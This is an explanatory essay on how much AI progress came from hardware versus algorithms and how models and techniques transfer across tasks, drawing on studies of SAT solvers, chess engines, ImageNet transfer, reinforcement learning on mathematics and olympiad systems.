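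| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

Error fell as the networks grew, but the nine-layer network had fewer weights than the five-layer one and did worse. At a fortieth of the speed, training the best network would have taken about 190 days.

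The previous best published error was 0.39%, from a more complex method. Cireşan and colleagues improved on it by four digits out of 10,000, which they call significant, although a count of 35 errors varies by about six by chance. Their improvement over earlier plain networks is more convincing, since a 2003 perceptron with a single layer of 800 neurons made 70 errors, twice as many. In a follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011), combining the votes of several networks reduced the error to 0.31%.

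The method was partly new. The group applied fresh distortions to every training image on each pass through the data, so the networks rarely trained on the same image twice. One type, elastic distortion, dated only from 2003. But the training algorithm was old, and the group concluded from results on one benchmark that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

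### Old and new satisfiability solvers

A fairer way to separate the effects of hardware and algorithms is to run old and new programs on both old and new machines. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this with satisfiability solvers in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), using a Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each of the same 200 problems.

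| Solver | Solved on 1999 machine | Solved on 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege_v3 (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Average of old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Average of new solvers | 94 | 191 |

Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. New hardware alone raised the old solvers' average by 27 problems, and new software alone added 41 on the old machine. Together they added 138. About half of the improvement therefore appeared only when new solvers ran on a new machine, and crediting that half to either hardware or software requires an arbitrary choice. The numbers depend on the problem set, which Fichte and colleagues chose so that old solvers would still have a chance.

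The old solvers gained very different amounts from faster hardware. It more than doubled the number of problems siege_v3 solved but let Grasp solve only three more, although both programs learn from contradictions. A simple backtracking solver by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, which does not learn from contradictions, solved 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one. Adding a preprocessing step that simplified each formula raised its count from 4 to 45. Whether a technique is compute-limited can evidently depend on implementation details that its name doesn't reveal.

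The new solvers depend on hardware too. MapleSat19 won the 2019 solver competition, but it did worst of the three new solvers on the 1999 machine. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern computers.

### Wu's method in olympiad geometry

The mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published his method for proving geometry theorems in 1978. The method places the figure in a coordinate system and turns the assumptions and the claim into polynomial equations. It divides the claim by the assumptions in a fixed order. If the remainder is zero, the theorem is true, except perhaps in degenerate cases such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line.

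For example, take a triangle with a right angle at (0, 0) and its other corners at (*u*, 0) and (0, *v*). Let (*x*, *y*) be the midpoint of the longest side. The assumption about *x* is 2*x* − *u* = 0. The claim is that the midpoint is as far from (0, 0) as from (*u*, 0), so

*x*² + *y*² = (*x* − *u*)² + *y*²

This simplifies to *u*(2*x* − *u*) = 0. The left side is a multiple of the assumption, so the claim holds.

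In January 2024 Google DeepMind presented AlphaGeometry, which combines a symbolic engine with a language model trained on 100 million synthetic proofs. It solved 25 of 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and DeepMind reported that Wu's method solved ten. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) retested Wu's method by translating the problems for an existing geometry program. It solved 15 on a laptop without a graphics card. Fourteen of these took less than five seconds each, and the other took three minutes.

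Wu's method and older symbolic methods together solved 21 of the 30 adapted problems, against an average of 22.9 for silver medallists. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry together solved 27, above the gold medallists' average of 25.9, because Wu's method solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed. AlphaGeometry's successor has since overtaken that combination. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that it solved 84% of all the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. The first AlphaGeometry solved 54% of that wider set, well below its rate on the 30 adapted problems.

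Sinha and colleagues showed that earlier testing had underrated the method. They never ran it on an old computer, so their result doesn't show that faster hardware made it useful. Hardware may have helped as well, since five seconds of work on a laptop would take 83 minutes on a machine a thousand times slower. But where the method failed, it ran out of memory rather than time. It either finished almost at once or used up the laptop's 16 GB within five minutes.

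### Evolution strategies

Engineers in Berlin developed evolution strategies in the 1960s. The method improves a system by trying random variations and moving towards those that score well. In the form that later AI researchers used, a program adds random noise *ε*ᵢ to the parameters *θ* of a neural network, measures the score *F*ᵢ of each of *n* noisy copies, and updates

*θ* ← *θ* + (*α* / *nσ*) Σ *F*ᵢ*ε*ᵢ

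where *σ* sets the amount of noise and *α* the step size. The method needs no backpropagation, only scores.

Evolution strategies are easy to spread over many processors. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI had each processor test its own copy of a neural network with random noise added. The processors had to exchange only the scores, since each could regenerate the noise the others had used. With more than a thousand processors in parallel, the researchers trained a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes. After an hour of training, the method was competitive with standard reinforcement learning on most of the Atari video games tested.

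Researchers still doubted that evolution strategies could work on very large networks, where random changes to billions of parameters seemed unlikely to produce an improvement. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to language models of that size and reported that it beat reinforcement learning in several ways, including consistency between runs. The models had already learned language through backpropagation, and evolution strategies only adjusted them afterwards, so the result does not show that evolution strategies could have replaced backpropagation.

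### How much came from hardware

Several researchers have tried to estimate how much of the progress in whole fields came from faster hardware and how much from better algorithms. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) attributed to algorithms whatever improvement faster machines did not explain. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so hardware accounted for roughly half to two thirds of the total.

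Her domains differ in how well the data support this:

- Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and noisy estimates are consistent with hardware causing about half of that.
- Go programs gained about one handicap stone a year for three decades, again with about half from hardware.
- In a set of physics simulations, hardware also accounted for about half, but the source had picked cases in which software had done well.
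- Solvers for mixed integer programming, which optimises plans involving whole numbers, roughly doubled in speed every year on the same machine.
- In satisfiability competitions, performance rose 5% to 15% a year depending on the type of problem.
- For factoring large numbers she could not tell how much hardware contributed.

Machine learning was the sixth domain in Grace's report. She describes the report as a collection of "first glances" and warns that fields with easily measured progress may improve faster than others. The US President's science advisers gave algorithms more credit, writing in 2010 that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors, as *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* recounts.

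Thompson and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The last column below gives the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

| Field | Gain for ten times the computing power | Data points | Variation explained |
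|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Temperature error falls by 0.33 °F | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 85% |

The protein result is based on five systems. The oil result covers one company, and only the variation that remains after removing the trend over time, which was removed because the easy wells run out. Thompson and colleagues also wanted to use data from Chevron, ExxonMobil and Total, but they dropped Chevron's because they did not trust it and the other two companies' because there were too few data points.

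The bigger problem is that algorithms and computers improved over the same decades, so the progress "explained" by a line fitted to computing power alone includes some that came from better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this when they write of computing power together with the algorithms needed to harness it. They defend the causal reading with engineering tests, such as weather forecasters running the same model for longer to see how much it improves. Those tests show that computation helps, but not that it accounts for 88% of progress in chess.

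Experiments with chess engines suggest that faster hardware accounts for a smaller share of progress. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that a recent version of Stockfish reaches Deep Blue's level on an ordinary 486 processor from 1994, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer in 1997. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), the blogger hippke ran Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, on a modern computer, and it lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish.

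The value of better software may also depend on the computer used for the comparison. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes measuring how little computation the new engine needs to beat the old one, and how much the old engine needs to beat the new one. In its hypothetical example, the new engine wins with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine would need 10,000 times the new hardware. Better software would then be worth a factor of 100 on the old computer and 10,000 on the new one. Fichte and colleagues found the same kind of interaction between software and hardware in their solvers.

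### A worked example from chess

If each doubling of computation adds a constant amount, then

gain = (gain per doubling) × log₂(speed ratio)

Thompson and colleagues' 242 points for a tenfold increase amount to 242 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 73 points per doubling. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the program Stockfish 8 examined 127,000 positions per second on a Pentium III from 1999 and about 71.5 million on an AMD chip from 2021. The ratio is about 563, or 9.1 doublings, which at 73 points per doubling predicts a gain of about 670 points. By the Elo formula, the program on the newer chip should score about 98% against itself on the older one.

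The prediction depends heavily on the gain per doubling. The Deep Blue team planned its hardware assuming a gain of 200 points for a tenfold increase, or about 60 per doubling. At that rate, the prediction falls to 550.

The measured effect of hardware is smaller still. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts Stockfish 8 at about 3,400 points with modern computing power and about 3,000 with that of 1997, a fall of about 400. The formula would predict a fall of more than 670 points, since a computer from 1997 was slower than the Pentium III.

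This is probably because the gain per doubling shrinks as play improves. Grace describes an experiment from the 1970s in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson had versions of his chess machine Belle play one another. Each extra level of look-ahead added about 200 points for versions rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. The formula is therefore most reliable for short extrapolations that use a gain per doubling measured at a similar playing strength.

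### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from cases like these that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper (*The Bitter Lesson*, 2019). He argues that researchers build their own knowledge into their programs because they work as if their computers will stay the same. This helps for a while, until general methods with more computation overtake those programs. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* lists chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as fields to which Sutton applies this argument.

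Sutton wants researchers to stop building in ideas about space, objects or symmetry. In a passage from his essay in *The bitter lesson of AI research*, he recommends building in only "meta-methods" that can discover such structure. Later work partly supports him. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a review that found strong adherence to the principle in 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, and a study in which general ways of stabilising training beat techniques specific to reinforcement learning.

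Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues in her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks, which made slow progress for decades because processors were poor at multiplying large matrices. Then researchers discovered that graphics cards, designed for video games, were good at it.

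Sutton and Hooker agree that hardware strongly affects which techniques succeed, but they disagree about which ones it favours. Sutton treats computation as a single resource that gets cheaper for everyone, so he expects general methods that can use more of it to prevail eventually. Hooker focuses on particular machines, each of which runs some calculations faster than others. On her view, decades of neglect are weak evidence about a technique's merit, because nobody may have built a machine that suits it. Specialised chips make this problem worse, since techniques that run badly on them fall further behind each year.

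The revivals support Hooker's account of which techniques came back and when. Cireşan and colleagues got a speedup of about 40 times from a graphics card. The vector instructions of an ordinary processor offered at most a fourfold speedup, and clusters of computers lost too much time communicating. Evolution strategies need very little communication, so they ran well on the kind of cluster that had been useless for Cireşan's perceptrons. Wu's method ran out of memory, a problem that a faster processor doesn't fix. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that chess programs based on neural networks lose more strength on slow machines than classical ones do. LeCun (2019) likewise writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software tools greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

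Sutton's rule holds in a weaker form. On MNIST, a plain network with enough computation narrowly beat designs that researchers had tailored to images. But the satisfiability solvers improved largely through better algorithms, so waiting for cheaper computation would not have been enough. Those algorithms are still consistent with his rule, because learning from contradictions is a general method that contains no knowledge about any particular problem.

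### Why a revival is not a transfer

Cheaper computation can improve several techniques at once. The five fields that Thompson and colleagues studied used game-tree search, simulated atmospheric physics, models of seismic waves and neural networks. The computers had more in common than the programs did. For example, IBM's RS/6000 technology was used in both Deep Blue and NASA's Mars Pathfinder. When weather forecasts and chess programs improve in the same decade because of cheaper computation, the progress is shared, but a better chess program still doesn't help predict tomorrow's temperature.

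Faster hardware also helps some fields more than others. A tenfold increase in computing power made weather forecasts a third of a degree more accurate but barely improved some satisfiability solvers. An old technique's success in one field is a reason to suspect that limited computation was holding back other fields too, but each one has to be tested.

More computation also doesn't change what input a technique needs. Wu's method ran out of memory on 11 of the 30 olympiad problems, and a larger computer might solve some of those. Sinha and colleagues could not state another four in the geometry program they used, so more memory would not have helped.

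## When one model or method serves many applications

Neural networks let one program use what another has learned, which shared hardware alone does not. Training stores what a network learns in its weights, and engineers can copy those weights into a system for another task. They can use the copied network as it is, train it further, or describe the new task to it in a prompt. Training on one kind of problem sometimes also makes the network better at another.

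### Reusing a network on new images

A network that classifies images turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer converts the features into a label. To adapt the network to a new task, engineers can replace the last layer with a small new classifier and leave the rest unchanged. They can also fine-tune the network, which means continuing to train all its weights on images from the new task. Or they can copy only the design and train it from scratch, which is technique transfer because the new network uses nothing the old one learned.

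Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) compared these options in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* ImageNet is a large collection of labelled web photographs that was for years the main benchmark in computer vision. The researchers took 16 networks that labelled between 71.6% and 80.8% of its test images correctly and tried each on 12 other image sets, including food, birds, cars and textures. They converted each accuracy *p* to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and averaged the results across the 12 sets. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer.

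Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on average across 12 other datasets. The correlation was 0.99 with fixed features, 0.96 with fine-tuning and 0.55 with training from scratch. Because these figures are based on averages, a correlation of 0.99 doesn't mean that the same network was best on every dataset. With training from scratch, the correlation was only 0.29 on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images but 0.86 on the larger ones, so a better design evidently needs enough data before its advantage shows.

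The result for fixed features did not hold when Kornblith and colleagues used publicly available versions of the networks. The correlation was then low and not statistically significant. The cause was a few training settings, such as dropout, that changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point but changed accuracy elsewhere by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks. Two networks with nearly the same benchmark score can therefore differ greatly in how reusable they are.

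Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 comparisons, but sometimes by less than one percentage point. One network reached 93.3% accuracy on car models when it started from ImageNet weights and 92.7% when trained from scratch. On aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%.

All 12 of these image sets came from the web, as ImageNet did. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, repeated the test on six sets that experts had collected for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and tuned the training settings carefully for each. For the networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet, the table shows how many points (out of 100) the score on each task rose for every ten points of ImageNet accuracy.

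| Task | Gain for ten ImageNet points |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images of cells | 2.9 |
| Naming animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 |
| Identifying diseases of cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grading eye damage from diabetes | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use in satellite images | 0.0 |

Older, weaker networks such as AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, fall on a much steeper line. Early improvements carried over to these tasks, but later ones mostly did not.

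A flat line could also mean that the networks had already reached the best possible score. Fang and colleagues checked this with data from public competitions, where the winning entries show what is achievable. On the eye-damage task the winning entry scored 0.936, while their improved networks scored about 0.89 whichever design they used. Varying the colours and angles of the training images raised the score by 0.03, so there was room to improve, but designs that did better on ImageNet did not score higher on this task.

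### Learning from examples in the prompt

A large language model can take on a new task without changing its weights, because a few worked examples in the prompt shift its predictions towards continuing the pattern. The model probably learns to continue patterns during pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict a huge amount of text, because ordinary text contains many lists, exercises and answers.

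OpenAI's GPT-3 made the ability to learn a task from a few examples widely known in 2020. According to *Natural Language Processing Models That Automate Programming Will Transform Chemistry Research* (2021), GPT-3 could pick out the names of compounds in a sentence after seeing three examples. About a dozen examples taught it to write commands for a program that draws protein molecules. Earlier, each task would have needed its own labelled data set and specialist model.

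GPT-3 could also write simple programs from a description in English, although nobody had trained it specifically for that. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced Codex, calls this ability "rudimentary" and notes that large text collections contain code. OpenAI built Codex by fine-tuning a GPT model on public code. The best version, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each. So the general model showed early signs of the skill, and further training on the task made it useful.

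### Training on mathematics and testing on everything else

Most developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning after pretraining. In the common version, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program grades them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and each correct answer earns 1 point. The average is 0.25, so before rescaling, training makes the correct answers more likely with a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones less likely with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 are wrong, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

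Mathematics suits this method because a program can check the answers. Researchers are now studying whether a model that gets better at mathematics in this way also gets better at other things.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested more than 20 openly available models that did well at mathematics. Most did not transfer their gains to other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred them better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, often from a stronger model.

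These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, guided only by the correct answers, and the other learned by imitating a larger Qwen model's solutions. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the programming test LiveCodeBench from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, reinforcement learning left the score almost unchanged at 70.0%, while imitation lowered it to 42.3%.

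They summarised the results in a transferability index:

index = (average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

The model trained by reinforcement learning had an index of 79.6 on other reasoning tasks. The index is based on relative gains, which depend heavily on starting scores, so it doesn't show that four fifths of the mathematical gain carried over. About 87% of the average gain on the four other reasoning tasks came from ACPBench, a test of reasoning about plans, where the model went from 10.7% to 65.4%. A later study with the same base model measured its starting score on ACPBench as 54.3%. With that figure, the index would fall to about 14.

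That later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), is the most direct check on the result. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained the same Qwen model for 200 steps on the 48,000 mathematics problems that Huan's team had used. They also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had already taught to follow instructions. The table gives scores in per cent before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

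| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Reasoning about plans | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
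| HEAD-QA | Medical exams | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval | Spotting false statements | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

The Qwen model improved at programming, science and planning in both studies, so the finding holds for reasoning tasks, though in a weaker form. For following instructions and spotting false statements, the two studies found opposite effects. Gemma, trained on the same problems, gained little in mathematics and lost a little on most other tasks. The large gain on CoQA may have more to do with style than skill, because answers are scored by their overlap with a short reference answer, and a model can score higher by answering briefly.

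Cheng and colleagues also confirmed that imitation does more damage than reinforcement learning. Their fine-tuned Qwen model dropped from 29.4% to 18.8% on LiveCodeBench and from 66.2% to 22.0% on IFEval. It scored zero on HaluEval, but this seems to be because the scoring program rejected the form of its answers rather than because it had lost knowledge. Imitation did better on GPQA, where it raised the score to 56.1%, compared with 47.3% from reinforcement learning.

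Other studies found different patterns. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), training on mathematics improved performance on unseen mathematics problems of every difficulty but brought only marginal gains in programming and science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. By contrast, in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised the average puzzle score from 9.07% to 24.08% with one training set and to 21.13% with another, while performance on programming got worse.

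Some skills don't transfer even to a closely related test. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), small models were trained on questions about what characters in a story know or believe. They gained more than 40 to 60 percentage points on the kinds of questions they were trained on, but did no better than before training on a held-out test of the same ability.

### What the extra training changes

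If training on almost any subject improves a model's mathematics, the model may not be learning mathematics from those subjects. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects at a time and tested it on all four. The table shows the gain in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
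|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics hardly improved its logic. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already included a lot of mathematics, so training on any kind of reasoning brought out the model's mathematical ability. Pretraining had probably included few logic puzzles of the kind they tested, in which every character always lies or always tells the truth, so the model needed direct training on those.

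Part of the gain must have a simpler explanation. GPQA gives four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, yet the model started at about 10%, probably because it failed to finish its answers or gave them in the wrong form. Training on mathematics raised its score to 19.6%, which is still below guessing, so the rise is weak evidence that the model improved at science. Reinforcement learning on any subject rewards a base model for finishing with an answer that a program can read, which helps on every test.

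*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports this reading. Its experiments replaced mathematics problems with ordinary chat requests, and replaced answer checking with another model that scored the quality of each reply. The resulting gains in mathematics and programming nearly matched those from training on mathematics.

Cheng's team grouped the Qwen model's written solutions by strategy, such as exhaustive search or an algebraic shortcut. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers from before training with 16 from after. The model used fewer strategies per question after training, with the average falling from 3.24 to 2.66. About 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy that was missing from the 16 earlier ones. Those strategies weren't necessarily new, because one that the base model used 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers in 72% of cases.

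They explain both gains and losses with a simple model, in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. In the idealised limit, reinforcement learning removes the strategies that training did not favour and keeps the rest in the same proportions. Suppose the base model tries strategy A on 60% of attempts, B on 30% and C on 10%, and mathematics training favours A and B equally. Afterwards it tries A on 67% of attempts, B on 33% and C on none. A new task that only B can solve becomes slightly easier, while a task that needs C becomes impossible. So the same training can help one subject and harm another without adding or deleting any skill.

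The number of attempts a model gets can also reverse a comparison. If *R* is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *R*)ᴺ

A model will almost always fail a problem with *R* = 0.001 on a single attempt, but with 1,024 attempts its chance of at least one success is about 64%. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, mathematics training raised the Qwen model's single-attempt score from 15.7% to 33.5%. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 90.0% of the problems and the trained model 83.3%, a difference of two problems. Training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

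Results were different on BoxNet, an automatically generated puzzle. Mathematics training raised the base model's solve rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Cheng and colleagues argue that even such a gain need not involve a new strategy, because it can come from one the base model used very rarely.

### Games and simulated environments

Games are a stricter test of transfer because a game like Snake looks nothing like a geometry problem. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports that training a model on two simple games by reinforcement learning made it 12.3% better on math tests with pictures, whereas training by imitation made it 1.9% worse. Snake, which is played on a grid, helped most with coordinates and algebraic expressions, while a game about rotating three-dimensional objects helped with angles and lengths. This suggests that the model learned something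 specific from each game, because a general improvement in how it wrote answers would have helped all the categories equally.

Variety in the training seems to matter. In *Stratagem* (2026), training on several games gave better results than training on a single one on six of nine tests of mathematics, science and programming. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one of six families of visual task and tested them on all six. To compare the families, its researchers added up the improvements each one brought:

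*B*(*s*) = Σₜ max(0, Δₛₜ)

Here Δₛₜ is the change in performance on task family *t* after training on family *s*. Training on general cognition tasks scored 33.1, and training on geometry scored 17.1. The sum counts losses as zero, so it overstates the benefit of training on geometry, which made the models worse at some other tasks. The researchers attribute such losses to default strategies that work in the training family but fail elsewhere. Transfer was even rarer in games with many turns.

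Written reasoning appears to help a skill move from one environment to another. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents (models that act in an environment step by step) on simulated household chores and then tested them on simulated online shopping. Agents that wrote out their reasoning before each action succeeded 30.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for agents trained to act without it. On the chores, leaving out the reasoning sometimes helped, raising one version of the agent from 73% to 77%. Without written reasoning, an agent can learn shortcuts that work only in its training environment, and testing it there won't reveal the problem.

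### From a specialist to a generalist in olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems a year for the world's best school pupils. In 2024 the strongest AI entry was a pair of specialist systems from Google DeepMind, one for geometry and the second, AlphaProof, for the other problems.

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. It is another case of technique transfer because it combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method. Few Lean problems existed for it to train on. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind had a model translate ordinary problems into Lean, which produced about 80 million formal problems. For a hard problem, AlphaProof generates many variants and trains on them before trying again.

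In 2024 AlphaProof solved three olympiad problems, including the hardest. It and the geometry system together earned the equivalent of a silver medal. The conditions were looser than for the students. People first translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems of that year's olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the pupils' time limit. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its own. Later claims go beyond school competitions to open problems such as the cycle double cover conjecture.

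A general model overtook the specialized system within a year, but this doesn't show that its general ability carried over to mathematics. Google said it had trained its model on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and hints on how to approach olympiad problems. OpenAI credited its model's success to general advances in reinforcement learning, not to methods made for the task. Neither company published its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the mathematical ability came from training on mathematics. The old and new systems were also never tested on the same problems under the same conditions.

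The generalists also gave up automatic proof checking, since a proof written in English needs an expert to check it. Lean checks every proof AlphaProof completes, though someone still has to confirm that the translated problem matches the original. In response, developers of specialist provers have adopted the generalists' use of ordinary language. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes Kimina-Prover, which alternates between ordinary language and Lean code while it reasons, and DeepSeek's provers, which also combine the two. The field has partly moved towards single models that do both formal and informal mathematics.

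### Cyber ability as a by-product

In 2026, developers of leading language models made a stronger claim of transfer. They said that general improvements in coding and reasoning had, as a by-product, made their newest models much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The claim is plausible, because a model that can trace what a program does and work through a long task can also notice where the program goes wrong, which is the first step in both fixing a flaw and exploiting it.

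Independent tests of the finished model have confirmed that its ability to attack software is real and has grown quickly, but they can't show where that ability came from. Finding the source would take a record of the training data and of the problems used in reinforcement learning, and ideally a second model trained without any security material. Public code and text describe many past flaws and attacks, so a developer can truthfully say that it never trained a model to attack software even though the training data included a great deal about how to do so.

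### The objection that the training data was simply wider

The same doubt applies to most of the evidence from language models. A model that answers questions about both law and chemistry may just have been trained on text about both. In that case one set of weights serves two applications, but learning one subject did not help the model learn the other, and it should fail on a subject missing from its training text.

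Such a model still shows system transfer, but the doubt matters to anyone who wants to predict how it will do on unfamiliar work.

Several of the results above fit the objection. GPT-3's training data included code before it wrote any, and the Qwen models gained most easily in mathematics, which their pretraining probably covered well. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) adds a less obvious confounder, the teacher model used in distillation. In its experiments, a smaller student model wrote answers and a stronger teacher model corrected them token by token. Students trained only on programming or science questions generally improved at mathematics. The teacher was good at mathematics, and its corrections passed on some of that ability even when the question was about something else. Improvement at mathematics after training only on code is therefore weak evidence that the code caused it.

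A clean test of transfer needs a task known to be absent from training and a comparison model that went through the same training without the source subject. To find out whether mathematics helps programming, for example, researchers would pretrain two models on identical material, except that one collection contains no mathematics, and compare the programs they write. The experiments with Qwen and Gemma can't settle this because the base models had already been trained on unknown amounts of mathematics and code. They isolate only the effect of the last stage of training.

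In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) came closer by controlling all of the models' training data. They generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams of quantities that depend on one another, so the same calculation could appear as a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They then pretrained small, 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of these problems.

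In one experiment, models were pretrained on problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations then improved the models on problems with 15 to 20, which had appeared at neither stage. Reinforcement learning on problems within the pretraining range made the models more reliable at those problems, but no more likely to solve them at least once in 128 attempts. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were mostly too hard for the models to learn from. The improvement on problems with 15 to 20 operations is transfer to a task known to be absent from training, although the task was a longer version of a familiar one.

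A second experiment varied the story setting of the problems. During pretraining, the models saw problems of every length in setting A but only the simplest ones, with two operations, in setting B. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at every length. When B made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining problems, the models still failed at B after reinforcement learning. When it made up 1%, they succeeded even on B problems with 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can build on a skill only if pretraining has introduced its basic elements.

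The result only partly supports the objection. The models needed some exposure to the target task, but a very small amount of the simplest kind was enough, so wide coverage of the task did not produce the ability. It is still unclear how much of the skill transferred from setting A, because the models also practised long problems in setting B during reinforcement learning, and the experiment had no comparison model that had never seen setting A. Both settings also used the same arithmetic, so they were much more alike than mathematics and medicine are.

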